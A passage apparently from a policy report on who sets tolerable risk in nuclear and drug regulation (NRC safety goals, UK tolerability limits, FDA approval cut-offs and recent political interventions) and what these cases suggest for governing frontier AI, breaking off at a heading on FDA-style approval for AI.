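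The nuclear industry's trade association suggested that the yearly risk of death for the most exposed person stay below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, suggested an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000. The NRC eventually chose a goal of about 1 in 2 million for prompt deaths. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different people and different kinds of death, but better data would not have closed the 200-fold gap between the highest and the lowest.

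The NRC at least chose its number in public. It held two workshops in 1981 with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, and began trying out a revised version in 1983. It adopted the final policy in August 1986 without a vote in Congress.

### From one-tenth of one per cent to a core damage target

The 1986 policy begins with two qualitative goals. People near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The commissioners then translated "no significant additional risk" into a percentage. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal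 cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Americans' yearly risk of dying in any other kind of accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the first objective comes to 5 in 10 million. Nobody can observe a risk that small at one plant, so NRC staff converted it into a release frequency that engineers can calculate. Let *f* be the yearly frequency of a large release of radioactivity early enough to reach people before they evacuate, and let *c* be the chance that such a release kills a given person within a mile. That person's yearly risk is *f* × *c*. For a very bad release at the Surry plant in Virginia, analysts had put *c* at 3 in 100. A plant with that value of *c* meets the objective if *f* is below 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The staff used a stricter round figure, 1 in 100,000. They used the same method for cancer.

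| Step | Prompt death, within one mile | Fatal cancer, within ten miles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Goal: 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Chance of death if the worst release occurs | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Engineering target, per reactor-year | Large early release below 1 in 100,000 | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly risk for a plant exactly at the target | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

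The choice of percentage is the value judgement in this chain, and the steps below it are estimates. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%, and the commissioners acknowledged that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be "significant". The advisory committee had already proposed the core damage target of 1 in 10,000 in 1980, so the calculation shows that an existing target was strict enough to meet the goal, not where the target came from.

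An engineering target can also change the policy it is supposed to carry out. The 1986 statement also proposed a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it didn't define "large". Staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the commissioners let them stop. The advisory committee had warned against subsidiary targets so conservative that they amounted to a new policy. Similarly, whoever translates the public's risk limit into a test score that serves as a capability threshold for an AI model may tighten or loosen that limit without the authority to do so.

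The goals also cover only deaths, not the loss of land that people can't return to. That loss was a large part of the harm at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami led to three meltdowns in 2011. NRC staff later gave the commissioners the option of exploring a policy on property damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on costs and benefits.

The commissioners said in 1986 that the goals could not be the sole basis for a licence, and in 1990 they told staff to use them to judge the regulations, not individual plants. A plant that complies with the regulations is presumed to give adequate protection. When the NRC drafted a new rule for advanced reactors, its commissioners unanimously agreed not to write the health goals into it, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). The draft instead let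 applicants propose their own "comprehensive risk metrics", subject to the NRC's approval. Thirty-eight years after their adoption, the goals still informed decisions without determining them, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI risk thresholds, and the commission kept most of the power.

### When cost may count

Safety technology improves after a plant has opened, so regulators have to decide when to make owners install it. The industry calls such changes backfits. In the early 1980s some NRC staff raised safety concerns that utilities believed they had to address to get approval. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had not analysed the costs and benefits of the resulting changes in detail. The commissioners responded in 1985 with a rule that a backfit must substantially increase safety and that the increase must justify the cost.

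The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost when ordering a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. The judges read the Atomic Energy Act as requiring the NRC to ensure adequate protection regardless of the cost or the owner's ability to pay. In their reading, the NRC may also require safety measures beyond adequate protection, and may decide how much weight to give the cost of those measures.

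Suppose a plant needs a $200 million repair to give adequate protection. The owner has to pay for the repair or close the plant. If the plant already gives adequate protection and the repair would avert harm worth only $50 million, the NRC can decide not to require it.

The 1985 rule had respected part of this distinction, since it did not let cost excuse an owner from an existing safety requirement. But the NRC's lawyers told the court that the agency would consider cost if it ever redefined adequate protection, and the court held that it could not consider cost then either. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to say so, as a later NRC account explains, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

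The ruling is less restrictive than it sounds. The court accepted that adequate protection permits some risk, and it let the NRC decide how much. It is hard to see how anyone could choose 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 10 million as an adequate level of risk without some idea of what the difference would cost. If a legislature copied the standard for AI, its regulator would have a good answer to a developer who says that safety is too expensive. But the regulator would also have a reason not to mention cost when defining "adequate", even if cost had affected the definition.

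### Britain's limits and the Sizewell B inquiry

Britain got its numbers for tolerable nuclear risk because a planning inspector asked for them. Sir Frank Layfield, a barrister, ran the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast, from 1983 to 1985. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then ran the nuclear inspectorate, later recorded that he found the inspectorate and the state electricity company using safety criteria that did not match. Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for workers and the public, and added that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The resulting document, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (HSE, 1988), quotes this remark at the start.

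Ministers stayed out of the choice. They approved Sizewell B in March 1987, before the guidelines existed. That December a minister told Parliament that HSE planned to publish a discussion document (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1987). When it appeared, the Energy Secretary, Cecil Parkinson, was asked what he would do. He replied that the Health and Safety Commission, HSE's supervisory board, would consider comments before forming its own view (Hansard 1988). By July, 24 organisations and individuals had commented, according to another written answer (Hansard 1988), too few to give the guidelines much of a foundation in public opinion.

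The document, which HSE revised in 1992, divides risk into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators normally ask for nothing more. HSE set the limits by comparing them with risks people already run, such as death in traffic. The Independent reported that HSE asked for a stricter maximum of 1 in 100,000 for the public for new nuclear stations.

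Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This test goes back to a 1949 case about a miner's death, in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Parliament used similar language in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

Suppose 1,000 people near a station each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000, and a new valve would halve that risk for the remaining 40 years of operation. The valve would avert 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 40 = 0.4 deaths. If the authorities value a death averted at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000. A valve that costs £1.5 million would cost more than the benefit, but the operator would probably still have to fit it, because a cost less than twice the benefit is hardly in gross disproportion to it. The operator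 probably wouldn't have to fit a valve that costs £50 million, which is more than 60 times the benefit.

The British scheme is more open about cost than the American one. Cost affects decisions throughout the middle band, with a deliberate bias towards safety, but stops mattering at the limits. Regulators still have a lot of discretion, because somebody has to judge what counts as "gross". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from HSE, says it keeps tolerability "at the heart" of its framework. Its accident targets are not legal limits. According to ONR guidance, they derive from policy statements and from arguments about acceptable risk at public inquiries.

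### Parliament's choice in Germany

Germany's constitutional court ruled on the division of labour in its 1978 Kalkar judgment, which concerned a fast breeder reactor then under construction. A lower court had asked whether the Atomic Energy Act was too vague for such a novel reactor. The constitutional court held that the basic decision for or against nuclear power belongs to Parliament, because it affects citizens so deeply, and that Parliament had made that decision. It held that Parliament did not also have to specify the permitted risk. The Act requires the precautions necessary according to the state of science and technology, so the level of protection rises as knowledge improves, without repeated amendments.

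The judges held that once precautions have made harm practically inconceivable by the best available knowledge, citizens must bear the remaining risk as part of living in a technological society. They added that Parliament might have to reconsider if circumstances changed. A numerical limit in the statute would have been easier for citizens to check, but it could have protected them less well as engineers learned more. The German approach is demanding for the licensing authority, which must decide what the state of science requires, and for the courts that review its decisions.

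In 2011 the Bundestag used the power the court had described. After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government shut the oldest reactors for three months and asked its Reactor Safety Commission, a technical body, to review the whole fleet. The review found weaknesses, but also that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. The government also appointed an ethics commission, whose members included scientists, church leaders and former politicians. That commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The Bundestag voted for a phase-out that June, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.

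Critics of the phase-out object that no technical finding supported it. That objection has some force as an argument about energy policy, but it doesn't show that the wrong people decided. The technical reviewers could assess how German plants compared with Fukushima, but their expertise couldn't settle whether Germans should keep living with the remaining risk. The constitutional court took much the same view in 2016, when it held that lawmakers could speed up the phase-out without new evidence of danger, though they owed the utilities some compensation.

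### Political intervention since 2025

American politicians have lately pushed in the opposite direction. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement to include regulating without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, by November 2026. He wanted decisions on new reactors within 18 months of an application and told the commissioners to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety. He also ordered cuts to the advisory committee that had drafted the first safety goals.

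Three weeks later the President dismissed Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. Hanson was a commissioner who had chaired the NRC when it considered the advanced-reactor rule. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the President's removal power, the remaining commissioners have had little legal protection from being dismissed in the same way.

Parts of the order concern things that elected officials can properly decide, such as how quickly an agency should work and how much the country needs electricity. But Trump also told the NRC to reconsider a method of estimating risk, the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. The effect of very low doses was one of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, so the choice of model has always been partly a matter of policy. But a government that thinks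 protection has become too expensive could openly raise the permitted risk. If it gets the same result by changing the dose model, the public will see a lower estimate of harm and may not notice that the government has made a value judgment.

The order is also in tension with the 1987 ruling. A President can tell the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC cannot consider economic cost when deciding what protection is adequate. The commissioners can still redefine "adequate" on other grounds, and they would have an incentive to find such grounds if they feared dismissal.

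Britain's government has intervened less forcefully. A Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 and blamed high costs partly on "a deeply ingrained culture of complacency and extreme risk aversion", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. The summary in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommends that the Prime Minister issue a "Strategic Steer" to regulators and companies. It also recommends a single Commission on Nuclear Regulation, which would hear from regulators, industry and others in public and then have the final say on all major decisions.

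The Taskforce also wanted a review of how regulators apply risk tolerance and of the limits on how many people may live near a station. *Nuclear options*, by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, calls the reasoning sound but warns that people could easily mistake it for a weakening of safety rules. The Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations and promised legislation within two years, according to *Fingleton Review Comment* by Policy Exchange, a think tank that supports the review.

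A steer of this kind is close to a remit, a published instruction that sets an expert body's objective and leaves individual decisions to that body. In their steer, ministers asked for faster delivery that is safe, secure and affordable. To meet Tucker's demand for a clear order of priority, they would also have to say whether speed or safety comes first when the two conflict.

### What delay costs, and what haste might

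Supporters of faster licensing have a serious argument that delay causes deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. A large reactor produces about 8 billion in a year. If coal replaces that output, a year's delay causes between 8 and 160 deaths. A reactor that just meets the NRC's cancer goal of 2 in a million, with 100,000 people living within ten miles, would cause 0.2 expected deaths a year among them. On these figures, one year of delay causes as many deaths as 40 to 800 years of operation at the limit.

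The comparison overstates nuclear power's advantage in some ways. Modern coal plants are cleaner than those of 1980, and the alternative to a reactor may be gas, wind or solar power instead of coal. The reactor figure excludes people more than ten miles away and the loss of contaminated land. It also assumes that the reactor meets the goal, and a regulator in a hurry may be worse at checking this. Even so, a regulator that counts the deaths it might permit but not those it might prevent will be too strict whenever the alternative is dirtier. The NRC's second qualitative goal, which compares nuclear power with competing technologies, was an attempt to account for this.

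Critics answer that governments have tried mixing promotion with safety before. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it did both. Japan's nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the Japanese parliament's investigation of Fukushima blamed the accident on collusion between government, regulators and the operator. Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) complains that the British Taskforce treated contested opinions as facts, including the view that nuclear power is needed to reach climate targets. Campaigners object in Beyond Nuclear International's *No Three Mile Island in Suffolk* (2026) that the review team included no environmental experts. They also point out that a minister approved Sizewell C, the next station on the same site, against the recommendation of five independent planning experts.

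In that decision, a politician overrode the experts on planning consent, but the nuclear regulator ruled separately on the site licence. This distinction matters because a minister can plausibly claim to know better than planners whether a country needs a power station, but has no comparable claim about whether its cooling system will work.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

If a public body set a numerical risk goal for frontier AI, copying the NRC's number would be a mistake. The NRC's goal protects an average person who lives near a plant, while a frontier model could put everyone at risk. If each of 340 million Americans faced a yearly risk of death of 5 in 10 million, the expected toll would be 170 deaths a year. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1.7 million people has the same expected toll, but few legislators would call that an insignificant additional risk.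 A goal for AI would need a separate limit on very large events, like the Dutch rule that requires a much lower likelihood as the number of deaths grows.

Estimating the risk is the larger difficulty. Nuclear engineers can multiply probabilities because they have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and physical models of what happens to overheated fuel. But NRC analysts later reported that operating experience after 1975 had revealed failures the first study had not fully recognised, including leaking pump seals and faults that disable several systems together. They advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000.

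A plausible risk calculation can be badly wrong if it ignores faults that disable several systems at once. If each of two generators fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If 5% of failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a shared design error, both fail about six times in 10,000. Copies of one AI model share all their weights, so an assessor who treats them as independent safeguards against each other may underestimate the risk by much more than a factor of six.

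Nuclear engineers can also check their risk estimates against some history. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have had large core-damage accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one accident per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American target, though the reactor designs differ and a single tsunami caused three of the five accidents. Ziosi and colleagues found no relevant historical data for loss of control over an AI system.

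Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure in which assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, trace how each could lead to harm, and place every pathway in a band of likelihood and severity. They must write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, which usefully allows outsiders to dispute them. But the bands depend on the assessors' judgement, whereas a reactor study could use failure records.

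Barrett, Murray and colleagues went further in quantifying risk in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and broke each into steps. For each kind, human experts, and language models standing in for experts, used AI systems' scores on tests of hacking skill to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible harm.

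Cybercrime is probably the best place to start, because attacks are common enough to leave records. Even there, if each of the four inputs could be three times too low, the estimated harm could be 81 times too low. Estimates this uncertain can help a developer decide which safeguard to build first. They could not justify a regulator's decision to block a model for exceeding a limit by a factor of two, and the developer's lawyers would challenge the decision on that basis. The NRC has observed that expert judgement can be as reliable as a quantitative model that lacks sufficient data.

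Elected officials can still state a goal for AI now. The NRC and its predecessor licensed dozens of reactors under a goal stated in words before the numbers were set. They relied on pessimistic assumptions and layers of protection instead of a risk estimate. But during those years, plants were accumulating the failure records that made the numbers possible. A legislature that hopes to set a numerical limit for AI would have to require developers to report failures and near misses well before it does so, and to let outside analysts study them.

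## Medicines: approval by an agency, and ministers who overruled it

Drug regulators, unlike nuclear regulators, can require a company to give its product to a few thousand people and a placebo to as many others, then count what happens to each group. They therefore know far more about the risks of a new medicine than anyone knows about those of a new reactor or a frontier model, but this has not ended the arguments over who should decide whether a medicine's risks are acceptable.

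### What Congress decided and what it left to the FDA

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Since then, the FDA has had to refuse new drugs that lack this evidence and withdraw approval from older drugs that lack it, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

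The statute defines substantial evidence as well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its maker claims (quoted in D.C. Circuit, 1972), but it doesn't say how much evidence is enough. Congress required new medicines to be approved and companies to prove their case, but it left the method of proof largely to scientists and set no tolerable level of risk. Nearly every medicine has side effects, so the FDA judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it. For example, it may accept dangerous infections as a side effect of a leukaemia drug but not of a headache pill.

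Politicians also kept the power to intervene. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* provisions, a company files its application with the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the President's cabinet. Secretaries have delegated the decision to the FDA, but the President can dismiss its commissioner at will. The FDA never had the legal protection that the Federal Trade Commission lost in 2026, and its freedom from political direction has always depended mostly on custom.

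### The risk tolerance inside a statistical cut-off

Even if a drug does nothing, the patients who take it may do better than the others by luck. A trial usually counts as a success only if a useless drug would produce a result that good no more than 2.5% of the time. A stricter cut-off lets fewer useless drugs through, but in a trial of the same size it also rejects more useful ones. Rudner's argument about inductive risk applies here, because the right cut-off depends on which mistake is worse, and that varies with the disease.

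Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the cut-off that would minimise expected harm to patients. They imagined a drug that was equally likely to work modestly or to do nothing except cause side effects. If the FDA approves the useless drug, each future patient suffers a loss *c*₁. If it rejects the useful one, each suffers a loss *c*₂. The trial also causes losses, since some participants take a useless drug and everyone outside the trial waits longer for a useful one. They then searched for the trial size and cut-off that gave the lowest expected loss.

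They took both losses from US data on the burden of disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For *c*₁ they used the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07. For *c*₂ they used the severity of the disease, which they calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.

Once the trial is over, the FDA should approve the drug if the probability that it works exceeds *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), the same rule as in the discussion of inductive risk. For pancreatic cancer this threshold is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9%. The third column of the table applies this formula to their rounded figures, and the other columns come from their results.

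| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds | Best rate of passing useless drugs | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% | 2,387 |
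| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives best cut-offs of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% is thus far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. In the 2015 model, conventional trials with the 2.5% cut-off are best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and only 15,000 to 25,000 patients. None of the 25 leading causes of death that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined fits that description. They add that medicine took its conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

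The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the figures. The model counts the whole burden of a disease as the loss from rejecting a useful drug, but a modestly effective drug would remove only part of that burden. If it removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same equations would give a best rate of about 3.5% instead of 27.9%. The model also assumes the same side effects for every drug and leaves out the money that patients and insurers waste on useless ones. But anyone who prefers 2.5% for every disease is also making assumptions about these losses, probably without stating them.

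For decades the FDA normally asked for two successful trials. If the trials are independent, a useless drug passes both 1 time in 1,600. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the default, as BioPharma Dive reported. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials questioned how Makary and Prasad had developed and announced the policy.

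Draft guidance followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the draft would let the agency loosen the 2.5% cut-off when there was already good reason to expect a drug to work, and warns that 2.5% may not be strict enough when there was little reason to expect it. Suppose 100 drugs each go through one trial, which working drugs pass 90% of the time and useless drugs pass 2.5% of the time. If only 10 of the drugs work, about 9 working drugs and 2 useless ones will pass, so roughly a fifth of the successes are false. If 50 work, fewer than 3% of the successes are false.

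That is a sensible use of statistics, but the guidance also changes the burden of proof. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. Appointed officials made this change using discretion Congress had granted 29 years earlier, and no legislator had to vote on it.

### The Delaney clause: a limit of zero

Congress went to the other extreme with food. The Delaney clause of 1958, which bans cancer-causing additives and later threatened saccharin, lets the agency decide whether a substance causes cancer but not how much cancer risk is acceptable.

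A limit of zero is easier to defend when chemists can't detect very small amounts. In the 1950s they could detect many residues at about one part per million, and within a few decades some at one part per billion. Toxicologists were also testing more substances on animals at high doses. The clause therefore applied to more and more products that posed only a tiny risk to people. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the FDA could not approve a cosmetic dye under the equivalent rule for colourings, although the agency put the lifetime cancer risk at 1 in 19 billion at most.

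The law on pesticides let regulators weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw food, but it treated some residues in processed food as additives, to which the Delaney clause applied. A residue could therefore be legal on a tomato but illegal in ketchup made from it. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides caused cancer but kept the rules allowing them, because it judged the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the EPA could not make this exception, because Congress had banned additives that cause cancer, however small the risk, and only Congress could change that.

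In 1996 Congress replaced the zero limit for pesticides with a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and nobody in the House voted against the change. The EPA has generally taken the new standard to allow an added lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million. The zero limit still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew permission for a red food dye that caused cancer in male rats, while stating that the dye did not cause cancer in the same way in people.

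The Delaney clause made responsibility unusually clear. Citizens who disliked the rule knew Congress had written it, and an agency could not quietly weaken it. But legislators took 38 years to correct it for pesticides, and the ban could keep a new pesticide off the market even if it was safer than one already in use. A law that prohibited any AI model that could give any help with a biological weapon would have a similar weakness, since testers who tried hard enough would probably find some help in almost every capable model.

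### Plan B: a minister overrules the agency

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that women take after sex. In 2011 girls under 17 needed a prescription for the one-pill version, and the manufacturer asked the FDA to remove that requirement. FDA scientists reviewed studies of whether adolescents could understand the instructions and use the pill safely, and they recommended approval. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed.

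On 7 December Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered Hamburg to refuse. She argued that the company had not studied the youngest girls who might use the pill, some of whom can become pregnant at 11. No secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug approval before. President Obama said Sebelius had made the decision herself, but he supported it and mentioned his own daughters.

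In April 2013 Edward Korman, a federal judge in Brooklyn, ruled that the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, and unreasonable". He found the Secretary's intervention politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and noted that the FDA had not demanded similar proof for other over-the-counter drugs. He ordered the agency to remove the age limit. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in June and approved the one-pill product for all ages.

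Korman objected to the reasons Sebelius gave, and his ruling leaves room for a secretary with better ones. Some voters thought parents should know if their daughter needed emergency contraception, and an elected government may well take that view into account. But Congress had told the FDA to judge safety and effectiveness, not parental authority. A government that wanted an age limit for moral reasons could have asked Congress for one. Sebelius instead justified the refusal by citing a gap in the data, a subject her own scientists knew better than she did.

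She was at least easy to hold responsible. She signed the order, gave reasons, and served a President who faced an election within a year. An earlier refusal to allow non-prescription sales of Plan B was much harder to attribute, and no minister had to defend it as a personal decision. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of allowing them in 2003, but the agency refused in 2004. The GAO later found that senior managers had been unusually involved, and that the office directors who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and did not sign.

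### Aducanumab: an agency departs from its advisers

In the Alzheimer's case, nobody outside the FDA gave the order. Biogen had tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears the protein amyloid from the brain, in two large trials with the same design. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit. Scans showed brain swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose.

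In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The agency's statistical reviewers were also unconvinced. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a different route, accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, in this case the reduction in amyloid. It gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a trial testing whether patients benefited. Three advisers resigned in protest at the approval.

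A looser statistical cut-off, such as the 5.1% that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for Alzheimer's, would not have resolved this, because two similar trials disagreed. The FDA's defenders could point out that patients had few alternatives and that many wanted to take the chance. In 2022 another amyloid-clearing drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial. That made the FDA's reliance on the substitute measure look more reasonable, but it did not show that aducanumab worked.

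FDA officials answered for the decision only indirectly. The advisers had no power to block it, and Congress had given the agency the discretion it used. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in clinical trials, which achieved much of what the advisers had wanted. In December two House committees reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities", including at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails between the FDA and Biogen in a year, some of which the agency had failed to document properly. Congress then gave the FDA clearer power to require follow-up trials to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

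Regulators find it hard to avoid this kind of close contact with a company that holds the data, and an AI regulator would need such contact too. Congress could later see that something had gone wrong because there were records of the contact and a published vote by people who don't depend on the company.

### Britain's price for a year of health

A safe and effective medicine may still cost more than it is worth to a public health service. In Britain one body licenses medicines, and another, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), decides whether the health service in England should pay for them. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health or two years at half that quality of life. For roughly two decades it normally recommended medicines that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each quality-adjusted life year gained.

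NICE, not Parliament, chose that range. The range matters because the health budget is limited, so money for a new drug comes from other care. In 2015 economists led by Karl Claxton at the University of York estimated that the health service gained a year of healthy life for roughly every £13,000 of additional spending. On that estimate, when the health service spends £30,000 on a medicine that gives one patient an extra year of healthy life, other patients, who can't be identified, lose more than two.

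On 1 December 2025 the British government announced a trade deal with the United States. The United States would exempt British medicines from threatened tariffs, and Britain would pay more for new medicines and raise NICE's threshold range to £25,000–£35,000 per healthy year. Ministers also proposed regulations that would let them direct NICE on the threshold. A medicine that costs £33,000 per healthy year would previously have needed special justification but could now pass.

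Formally, this arrangement is close to the one Tucker recommends for central banks. Ministers set a threshold in public, and experts apply it to each medicine. Elected officials can reasonably claim a say in what the country should pay for health. The problem is that ministers raised the threshold to protect exports and investment, not because they had concluded that a year of health was worth £5,000 more than before. Part of the burden will fall on patients who lose other care, though a published threshold at least lets opponents calculate that burden.

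### Vouchers and price deals

American medicines policy moved towards case-by-case bargaining in 2025, with companies negotiating with political officials over what they would get, without a rule fixed beforehand. In June the FDA launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. BioSpace's *FDA’s Commissioner’s Priority Voucher Program ‘Shrouded in Secrecy,’ Democratic Rep Says* (2026) reports that the vouchers rewarded companies for serving national priorities, including lower prices, and that Johnson & Johnson got one without applying. A drug that earns $100 million a month would gain about $900 million in sales from reaching the market nine months early.

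Makary's office chose who received the vouchers, and companies complained that they could not tell what he was looking for. Congress had not authorised the scheme. Several senior staff declined to sign off on approvals under it because of legal concerns, according to The Independent's *House lawmaker raises new concerns over FDA's ultra-fast drug review program* (2026). The FDA replied that its scientific centres, not the political appointees who awarded the vouchers, still decided whether to approve each drug.

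Some evidence supports that reply. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the agency had approved four products under the programme and rejected at least one. One of the four was a myeloma treatment that had cut deaths by 54% in a large trial, a drug that a regulator would have good reason to hurry. But the article also reports that the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, then reversed itself after President Trump reportedly spoke to Makary. If a President can start a review by speaking to the commissioner, other companies have a reason to seek the same favour.

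The White House was meanwhile negotiating prices with drug companies one at a time. It threatened tariffs, then offered three-year exemptions to manufacturers that agreed to lower some US prices and invest in the country. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks Answers On Most-Favored-Nation Drug Pricing Agreements* (2026) notes that 16 of the 17 companies first approached had signed by March 2026, and that neither the companies nor the administration had shown Congress the agreements. Bilodeau's *A hidden tradeoff in Trump’s drug pricing deals* (2026) reports deals with 26 companies by September.

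The two kinds of negotiation overlapped. On 6 November 2025 the White House announced pricing deals with Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, and on the same day the FDA awarded vouchers to obesity drugs from both. A company's price could therefore affect how quickly the FDA judged whether its drug was safe, though price has nothing to do with safety. This doesn't prove that either company got a favourable verdict in return for its deal. But reviewers who have a tenth of the usual time, and know that the President has announced the deal, are poorly placed to ask for another study.

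The FDA had put the programme on hold by mid-November 2026, according to *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). Makary had left by then, and the White House withdrew Heidi Overton, its nominee to run the agency. Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, expects that a Congress controlled by Democrats will now have to agree to the next commissioner. A voucher that one commissioner creates without a statute is easy for the next to cancel, so companies that planned around it had little to rely on.

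### FDA-style approval for AI

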